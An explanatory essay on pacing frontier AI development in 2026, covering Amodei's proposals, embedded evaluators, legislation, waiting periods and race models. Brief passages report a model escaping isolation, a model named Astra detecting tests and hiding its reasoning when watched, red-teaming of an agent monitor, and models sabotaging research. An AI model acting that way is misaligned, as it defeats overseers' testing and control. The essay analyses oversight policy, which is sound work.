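Amodei (2026) fills much of this gap in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Mynavi News reports that, under the testing principle, a government body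 or an authorised third party would examine the model, and the authorities could stop its training, internal use or release through a defined procedure. The pacing principle would turn the if-then rule into law by letting a regulator block training or deployment if a model reached a given level of ability without the matching safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports these principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that audits will constrain developers. The large laboratories already test their models before release, and a company that wants to game a risk report probably can. His doubt is reasonable, because an audit constrains a developer only if a bad result has a consequence that the developer cannot waive. The law could set some of those consequences in advance. For example, after a model escapes, it could forbid further hacking tests until an outside team has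 checked the isolation.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has ongoing access to an AI company, much like an employee's. Most evaluators get brief access to a finished or nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. This gives them a chance to question a dangerous test before it happens.

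In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

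Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in AI's good reputation whoever pays for the evaluations.

The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

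Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly object if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, but without revealing the contents. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For the same reason, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

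METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. A statement that "independent evaluators" have examined a model could therefore refer to very different levels of access and freedom to publish.

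These terms improve on earlier practice. In the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies had no right to approve the final publication, although they had held that right in some previous arrangements. But METR warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Since the October announcement, METR has published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on misaligned behaviour and on automated research. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities in this short exercise, which tested a kind of safeguard that matters before release.

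Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR cannot order a delay, though it can tell the public that a model is unsafe, which may embarrass Anthropic enough to make it stop.

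### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest relevant law. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

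The Commission can evaluate a model and ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover the European market, and developers do not need a licence to release a model. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, although the Code expects developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. A Commission order could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it would not clearly have prevented an incident like the one in July.

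American states have passed weaker laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and it gives the company a reason to make vaguer commitments, which are harder to break. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a framework for the California law that is separate from the one it really uses.

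New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amodei describes the act, along with California's law and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation. Such laws help outsiders learn what a developer is doing, but they do not require its model to pass a test.

Federal policy is mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's mandatory rules 17 months earlier (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting, but neither company signed.

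The signatories of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) promised four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator will check it independently, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Under the accord, these steps could later become law.

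The Accord rightly starts monitoring during training, but its enforcement is weak. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common auditor or testing method. A company can choose a lenient auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's own board.

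On 3 December, government officials and the companies agreed on a timetable (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired its external auditor and announced how it will stop models from gaining access to systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee should have met to review compliance.

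| Measure | Does it cover training or internal use? | Can anyone use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly | Yes, within the EU |
| State transparency laws | California's requires disclosure about internal use | No |
| June executive order | No, it concerns review before release | No, the review is voluntary |
| White House Accord | Yes, by promise | Only the company itself |
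| US export controls | Not designed for this | Yes, as happened in June 2026 |

The last row refers to the export control order that made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It shows that the American government can already stop a model quickly. But export controls are meant to keep goods and technology from foreign buyers, and they do not give developers a published safety standard to meet or an independent test to pass. A release law like the one Amodei proposes would limit the government's discretion as well as the companies', because officials would have to show that the model posed one of the listed risks.

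## Slowing the use of AI to build AI

A law that only controls releases leaves a company free to use an unreleased model to build the next one. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, called Model 2, and no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), its staff were using the model heavily to write code, run AI agents and generate data. Withholding Model 2 protects the public from its misuse but doesn't slow the development of the next model.

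Recursive self-improvement means developers use AI systems to build more capable ones, which then help build the next. Companies already do a limited version of this. In the full version, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. No model can do that yet, but Amodei wrote in November that AI may soon be able to.

### Why AI research gets rules of its own

A regulator can write separate rules for pathogen design and hacking, but faster AI research brings all such hazards closer at once, including any that nobody has thought of. A better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again. The people who test models, repair hospital software and pass laws may not keep pace.

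*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that progress might be fastest just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and the methods that kept earlier models under control stop working. Several bottlenecks could prevent this. Researchers may run out of easy improvements, new models take time to train from scratch, and experiments need a lot of compute. The talk treats each bottleneck as serious but not decisive.

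The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes mostly from Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code is a poor measure of progress, because discoveries may not increase in proportion to it. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* adds that about 30,000 AI agents work on research and engineering at the company. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the research and development tasks, meaning it can complete them from a simple instruction under human supervision. Anthropic used Claude to rate the tasks, and people then checked the ratings.

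METR's estimate is more useful because it measures the speed of progress and comes from outside the company. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, summarises METR's findings, published on 5 November. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, which means a year's progress takes between four and about nine months. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

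Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, draw a more cautious conclusion for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They accept that AI research is rapidly becoming more automated. They are less sure how much this will accelerate AI capabilities or create severe risks, and do not know whether the benefits of slowing the automation would outweigh the drawbacks.

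### Pacing, pausing and delaying a release

A pause temporarily stops some kind of development. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei did not sign. He says models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or carry out significant cyberattacks.

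Pacing slows development without stopping it. The forecaster Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing AI development to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing it to not strapping on a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he wrote that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. He still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

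Pacing and pausing can overlap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified level of capability, so a temporary pause is one way to pace.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts limits on compute or on automated research as pacing, but not a rule that makes companies hold back finished models for longer, because capabilities inside the company keep growing. Model 2 is an example. Delaying a release can still be worthwhile for the reasons that justify staged deployment, but a government that wants more time before the next generation of models has to restrict what happens inside the company.

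Pacing is also selective in that it leaves existing products alone. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even if nobody built anything more powerful, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit them. Like any slowdown, though, pacing delays the next model's benefits along with its dangers.

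### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and others signed later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They warned that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

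They asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say how much slower progress should be, what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide. Such a statement can attract signatures both from people who want to slow down at once and from people who only want the option.

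The signatories' personal comments show that the wording covered a range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted companies and countries to slow it together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed mainly so that everyone would know others also saw a possible need to coordinate. He wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thought US support was essential to the liberties of the free world. Edward Hughes of the company Inherent valued having time to understand how AI changes society. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people in the industry want a way to slow down, but weak evidence for any particular method.

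### Four proposals from the AI Futures Project

A week later Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published four methods, which they described as tentative ideas from less than a week's work. They would start with the simplest method and move towards better but harder ones, choosing either minimum compute shares or a cap on the age of models used for research.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which leaves none for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests fitting devices to the cables that connect racks of chips, so that inspectors can check how much data passes through. Large training runs need racks to exchange huge amounts of data, while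 racks that answer customers' questions mostly send and receive text. Serving text at Google's scale requires roughly 20 kilobytes per second into each rack, so inspectors could check that traffic stays below about 100 kilobytes per second.

Such a limit would stop a company from joining thousands of racks together for a large training run. It might not stop training within a single rack, which holds the equivalent of about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to fine-tune many models. A company could also save useful outputs from inference and train on them once the pause ended. Inspectors would also have to find every data centre.

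Requiring companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on particular uses would let some training continue. In an example from Lifland and colleagues, a company must spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 per cent for private work on capabilities. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check how it used its chips.

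The company must publish all the code and results from the 25 per cent of compute, with limited exceptions. This spares auditors from having to decide whether each experiment was safety research or capabilities research, which are often hard to tell apart. The company could still use that compute to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements too, and outsiders could spot blatant cheating. The exceptions are a weakness, because a company will want to use them for its most valuable results. It could also sell "external" inference to a friendly start-up that does AI research on its behalf, so auditors would need to check its large customers as well as its chips.

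Even if everyone complied, a fixed share might mainly cause a one-time setback. If a company's compute triples every year and the rule cuts the share for capabilities work from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the company has as much compute for that work as it had about two years earlier, but the amount still triples every year afterwards. This calculation ignores that research would probably also slow down for lack of experiments. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. They suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept secret to make it harder for companies to train for them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. If he is right, the government would have to guess how to adjust the shares.

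The model-age cap limits AI that builds AI more directly. A company could train any model it liked, but could use only older models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Besides slowing progress, this would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. Auditors would check which models the company's researchers and agents were using.

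A reader commenting on the proposal at the AI Futures Project found it hard to say when training ends. Developers keep adjusting a model for months after the main run, so a company could call a large improvement a minor update and keep the original date. It could also have a new model write software tools or training examples that researchers then use with an old one. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world experience of how the new models behave. A company could still get that experience by selling a new model or using it for other work, which the cap itself does not forbid.

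Lifland and colleagues would ideally set a limit on risk and let companies choose how to stay under it. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would act on their estimates. A company could advance quickly if it had a strong safety case, or it could adopt a safer method that was ten times less efficient. This approach would reward safety more directly than any rule about chips or dates.

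The assessors' judgements would be subjective, which Lifland and colleagues admit makes this scheme the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Companies could also game the assessments, as they could game a risk report. The limit could also be set too high. Lifland and colleagues use the example of 1 per cent existential risk per month, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would incur a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent, which few people would accept from any other industry.

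### Who could impose such a rule

Lifland and colleagues claim that the US government could today, with little preparation, require companies to pace development. A commenter replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares or capability caps. The president might try emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court has refused to let him use them for peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act is another candidate, but it exists to make factories produce more. The commenter estimates that passing a new statute and writing the detailed rules under it would take four to six years.

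Other readers answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government has already blocked AI models without a law written for the purpose. The June export-control order against Anthropic did block models this way, but it is a weak precedent for pacing because it cut off access to finished models and did not restrict training or research inside the company.

A new law is more likely than it was before the November elections, but it would still be difficult to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, along with several Republican senators who want action on AI. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed. But President Trump opposes pacing, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

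Companies cannot safely settle the matter among themselves either. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. A company that slows down alone does not face this risk. Existing exemptions give only partial protection to agreements, so companies would want the government to take part or Congress to pass a new exemption.

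### Anthropic's delay and its proposed speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow some of its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, describes two measures. Anthropic will postpone pre-training until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if its security and safety work is not ready. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Work on alignment, security and other safety research is exempt.

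Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an agency could extend the wait, and Amodei compares it to a nuclear reactor's control rod, which stops the chain reaction from running away while the reactor keeps producing power. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped to build the next one.

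A waiting period is a short version of the model-age cap, and a company could evade it in similar ways. Anthropic's rule covers a newly trained model that advances the frontier, so its scope depends on when training ends and what counts as an advance. A company might use a half-trained version for research before the waiting period starts. The exemption for safety research is another problem, because some of that research, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model a better research assistant.

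Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that the essay does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could easily fix this by asking METR, which already has evaluators inside the company, to inspect the records. A law would need to give such evaluators a right of access because, as another reader of the AI Futures Project observed, a company that admits auditors voluntarily can withdraw their access just when their findings would constrain its training.

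The proposed legal speed limit is still only an outline, and Tech Trenches notes that the essay gives no bill text or sponsor for it. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in October was narrower. It would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### How much time a wait gains

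A wait of 14 days delays the next model by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. In a toy example with assumed numbers, each generation needs 180 days of research at the starting speed, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. Without any rule, four generations take 180, 120, 80 and 53 days, or 433 in total.

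| Rule | Days for each generation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 180, 120, 80, 53 | 433 |
| 14-day wait | 180, 125, 85, 58 | 447 |
| 60-day wait | 180, 140, 100, 73 | 493 |
| 90-day wait | 180, 150, 110, 80 | 520 |
| Nine-month cap | 180, 180, 150, 120 | 630 |

Under the 14-day rule, researchers work at the old speed for the first 14 days of the second generation. The remaining work would take 166 days at that speed but takes 111 at the new one, so the generation takes 125 days instead of 120. If a new model makes research *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days adds *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days to each generation, provided the wait ends before the next model is ready. With *g* at 1.5, that is a third of the wait. Under the 90-day rule, the fourth model is ready 80 days after the third, so the third can't help build it. The last row counts nine months as 270 days and assumes that the starting model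 is already old enough to use.

The formula also shows why a waiting period suits this danger. If new models barely speed up research, the wait causes almost no delay. If a new model made research ten times as fast, the wait would delay research by nine-tenths of the waiting period. Because the delay grows with the speedup, regulators would not need to predict how large the speedup will be.

Without a wait, each generation in the toy case takes two-thirds as long as the last, so any number of generations would fit within 540 days. That result is absurd, and real companies would run into the bottlenecks long before that, since training alone takes weeks or months. Any fixed wait removes that limit, because the newest models cannot contribute until the wait is over. But fourteen days gained over more than a year is very little time to study four generations of models. Anthropic's rule is better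 understood as a trial of the procedure, and Amodei presents it as an experiment that the company may extend.

### Whether companies would use the time well

Slowing down reduces risk only if people do something useful with the extra time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. He wants researchers to use the time to study what happens inside models, test them more thoroughly and run their companies more carefully.

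Rodriguez reports that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, which weakens the evidence from its tests. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Better tests might take months to develop, and if a company trains a new model every few months, each test may be out of date by the time it works.

Anthropic's delay offers a little evidence of how a company uses extra time. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is unclear from the number how many of them mattered, and Anthropic is the only source for it. Better protection of model weights is a real gain, but it is different from learning how to control a more capable model, which is what the extra year or two is supposed to be for.

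How a company divides its resources may matter more than how long it waits. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic recently devoted about 6 per cent of its research and development compute to safety. In the toy case, a 90-day wait adds 87 days. If Anthropic kept the same division and its compute stayed constant, safety work would gain the equivalent of about five days of the company's entire research compute. Doubling the safety share to 12 per cent, with no wait, would add 26 days' worth over the original 433 days. Some work, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use, needs calendar time more than chips. The exemption for safety work could also shift the balance if Anthropic used its best model for safety while barred from using it for other research, though the rule does not require this.

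Lifland and colleagues would require at least five-sixths of the 30 per cent of compute not reserved for customers to go to published safety work. Fist and colleagues prefer incentives to a fixed quota. They would define in advance when automated research becomes severely dangerous, then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Unlike a waiting period alone, either approach directly addresses how companies use the time.

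Critics of a pause raised other objections in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the fear of a "compute overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause and companies make one large jump when it ends, which would be more dangerous than gradual progress. Careful companies would also lose ground to careless ones. The first worry applies less to a waiting period, because training continues and models still improve step by step. It applies more to Anthropic's six-week postponement, though six weeks of better chips would allow only a small jump. The second worry applies to anything a company does alone. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Whether American restraint would also let China catch up is a separate question.

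Some critics doubt that Anthropic is sincere about slowing down. In June, the company called for a way to slow or pause development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa later told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company went public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared. It concedes that some delay probably happened, since Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The critics' suspicion about motives is hard to test. Their complaint that outsiders cannot check the delay is stronger, and would be fair even if Amodei were sincere.

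Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never explains how to control the officials who would enforce the limit. He expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out. A wait that applied only to frontier models would spare most small companies at first, but it would raise costs for any that tried to reach the frontier.

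Mowshowitz criticises the essay from the opposite side, saying it does not explain why Amodei believes companies can build much more powerful AI safely, or how Anthropic would recognise that it was wrong and stop. A few extra months could help a great deal if careful management is enough to make AI safe, but if the problem requires a scientific breakthrough, a 90-day wait might only postpone the danger by 90 days. Anthropic's delay has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the company has said it will wait until it is satisfied but not what that would take. It could publish its conditions before training starts in January and let METR report whether it had met them.

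## Why companies and states abandon restraint

Anthropic's six-week postponement does not bind its rivals, who can use the time to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI may be safer if every company slows down together, but that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers and its lead. If this is a prisoner's dilemma, companies will need penalties to hold them back, though a very similar game has an easier remedy.

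### Two games

Suppose two companies must each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| Game | Both restrain | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Assurance game | 4 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

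In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Proof that the rival is holding back doesn't remove the incentive to race. Since racing gains 1 in either case, only an expected penalty of at least 1 removes this incentive. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty itself must be at least 4.

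In the assurance game, each company wants to hold back as long as the other does. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. Two companies that would both rather hold back may still race because neither trusts the other. Verification can be enough to prevent this, since an inspector who shows each company that the other has stopped raises *p* without any fines. Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. If one racer among five rivals is enough to remove the benefit of restraint, and the rivals decide independently, each must be more than about 87 per cent likely to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

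A company's view of how dangerous racing is can determine whether it faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Suppose a company in a prisoner's dilemma believes that racing carries some chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing. If it puts that chance at 1 in 4, its expected payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 3, the same as from joint restraint. If it puts the chance any higher, it would rather hold back if its rival does, as in the assurance game.

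Companies and governments looking at the same technology may therefore behave differently. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would make that offer. President Trump dismissed the warnings in September and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", TheWrap reported. If one side thinks like Anthropic and the other like Trump, verification only confirms to the first that the second is racing, and then both race. A penalty on the side determined to race would be enough to restrain both.

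Rivals who meet repeatedly can also punish cheating by racing in later rounds. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on failures of cooperation, lists three conditions for this to work: the players care enough about the future, the game has no fixed end, and each player can see what the others do. With the payoffs above, a company that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Cheating is not worthwhile if the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that threshold rises to 58 per cent. Quick detection therefore helps in a prisoner's dilemma too, provided there is a later round in which to retaliate. A company that believes self-improving AI will give the winner a permanent lead may not expect a later round.

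States have a further difficulty, because no court above them can impose a penalty. Weapons that one state builds for defence can alarm its neighbours, who then arm as well and leave everyone less secure. Dasdan points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats were discussing limits on such weapons. Two countries already at war are an extreme case, though. The paper concludes that coordination on AI is harder than it was on nuclear weapons, partly because it assumes that racing always pays and that verification is impossible. Governments that feared losing control of their own systems would not fit the first assumption. (How they might check one another is a subject for a later section.)

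### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replaced the choice between restraint and racing with a sliding scale of precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
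- *e* is the hostility between teams. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If it is small, a weak team can beat a strong one by dropping its precautions.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

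If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same level of safety, *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds a risk of *ε* to the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with both hostility (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*).

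Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everybody's. With *μ* set to 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole range of skill, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
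| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams makes every case safer. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *μ* at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

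Surprisingly, information about capabilities increases the danger in the model, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble and a leader that knows a rival is close has reason to cut precautions. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of hostility. With hostility at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

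Verification could avoid this problem, because the information in the model is about how capable each team is, and an inspector could report on precautions instead. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic could confirm that its safeguards work without telling OpenAI how good Anthropic's next model will be. Rivals would then have more reason to trust Anthropic, without any added reason to fear that they were falling behind.

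The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single winner, while real companies release one AI model after another and can all make money. Its teams also cannot make agreements or learn from a small accident. But the point about leads is useful. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A company that slows down alone risks losing a lead of a few months, whereas a rule that slowed every American company equally would use up part of the longer lead over China. It is unclear how long that lead would last.

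### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if no company is greedy or hostile. When any company can release a dangerous technology on its own, the one most optimistic about the consequences decides for everyone. Philosophers call this problem, which Sandberg's well-meaning laboratories had, the unilateralist's curse.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every company has ordinary judgement. Suppose that releasing a model would do 1 unit of net harm, and that five companies each estimate its net value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each company has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the release for a benefit, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58 per cent. The most optimistic of the five estimates is, on average, slightly above zero, so the company that makes it will often release the model in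 good faith.

If three of the five companies had to agree before anyone could release the model, a mistaken release would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still, but a release that would do 1 unit of good would then be approved only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent under the majority rule. The curse is therefore a good reason for companies to decide together, but without giving the most cautious one a veto.

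These figures probably overstate the effect, because real companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. But competition strengthens the effect, because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to believe the optimistic estimate. Felstead also suggests that each company may consider itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should be the one to keep going.

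### What companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a safety pledge that committed it to pause even if it had to do so alone. When it dropped the pledge, Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a team that knows its rivals' strength can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's offer in June also depended on its rivals, and Tech Trenches dismissed it as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

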